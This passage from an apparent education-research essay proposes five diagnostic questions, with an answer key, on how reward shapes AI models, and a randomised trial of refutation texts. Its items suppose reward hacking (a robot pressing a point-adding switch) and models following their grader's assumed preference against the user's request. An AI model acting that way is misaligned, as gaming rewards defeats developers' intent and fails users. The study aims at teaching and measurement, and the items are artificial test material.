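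Overcorrection can lead to worse predictions of what models do than the original error. People who believe that a model wants reward will at least expect it to exploit a faulty test, but people who have learned that "models don't care about reward" may not check for this.

### Five diagnostic questions

A test should therefore detect both kinds of error. The inventory that Marx and colleagues used has a good format. Most of its questions pair one correct statement with several false ones based on known misconceptions. Pupils judge each statement separately, so the test can show when someone accepts both the right answer and a wrong one. The following questions could work the same way, though they still need to be tested.

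1. In training, a robot earned a point for each piece of rubbish it put in a bin. It now finds a switch that adds points directly. Will it press the switch?
2. In training, an agent earned a point for reaching a key that always lay beside a door. The key and the door are now far apart. Where will the agent go?
3. A released model fails at the same kind of puzzle 1,000 times, in separate conversations. Nobody trains it further. Will it be better at the puzzle tomorrow?
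4. Developers want short answers, but their scoring program mistakenly gives 1 point for a correct short answer and 2 for a correct long one. The model already writes both. Which kind will training make more common?
5. Two copies of a model read opposite reports about what their grader prefers. Each then follows the preference it read about, against the user's request. What does this suggest?

| | Correct answer | Answer that a misconception predicts | Answer that overcorrection predicts |
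|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The description does not settle it | Yes, because it wants points (reward-wanting) | No, because models can't care about reward |
| 2 | The description does not settle it | To the key, because that earned the points (selected-goal) | To the door, because trained goals always go wrong |
| 3 | No, because its weights have not changed | Yes, because it has practised (striving) | No, because developers write all its rules |
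| 4 | Long answers | Short answers, because the developers meant those (reward-as-message) | Neither, because reward doesn't affect what a model does |
| 5 | This model acts on beliefs about its grader | All models trained with reward do this (reward-wanting) | Nothing, because a model never sees its reward |

No single question is enough. Someone who believes that models want reward will answer the fourth question correctly for the wrong reason, and will probably choose the key in the second. A cautious person who always answers that nobody can tell could get the first two right, but would fail the third and fourth.

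### A controlled trial

Researchers could use these questions to test whether the refutation text works and whether its second paragraph, on reward-seeking and cheating, is worth including. They would randomly assign 450 adults with no training in AI to three equal groups. The first group would read a plain explanation of the weight update. The second would read the same explanation with the misconception stated and rejected, but without the paragraph on reward-seeking and cheating. The third would read the full text. Neutral details about scoring programs would keep the three texts equally long.

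All participants answer the questions immediately after reading and answer reworded versions six weeks later. They take no test beforehand because it could alert the plain-text group to the misconception, and random assignment should make the groups similar. Each person receives one score for misconceptions and another for overcorrection. If a quarter drop out before the delayed test, about 112 people will remain in each group. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations between two groups, which is about the average advantage of refutation texts in science.

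If stating and rejecting the misconception helps, both groups that read a refutation should accept fewer misconceptions than the plain-text group. If the extra paragraph helps, readers of the full text should overcorrect less than readers of the shorter refutation. But if they also accept more misconceptions, the paragraph has weakened the correction, and teachers would have to decide which error matters more.

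The researchers could add a few simple, timed true-or-false statements to the delayed test. The answers would help show whether readers still had the intuition behind the belief that models want reward.
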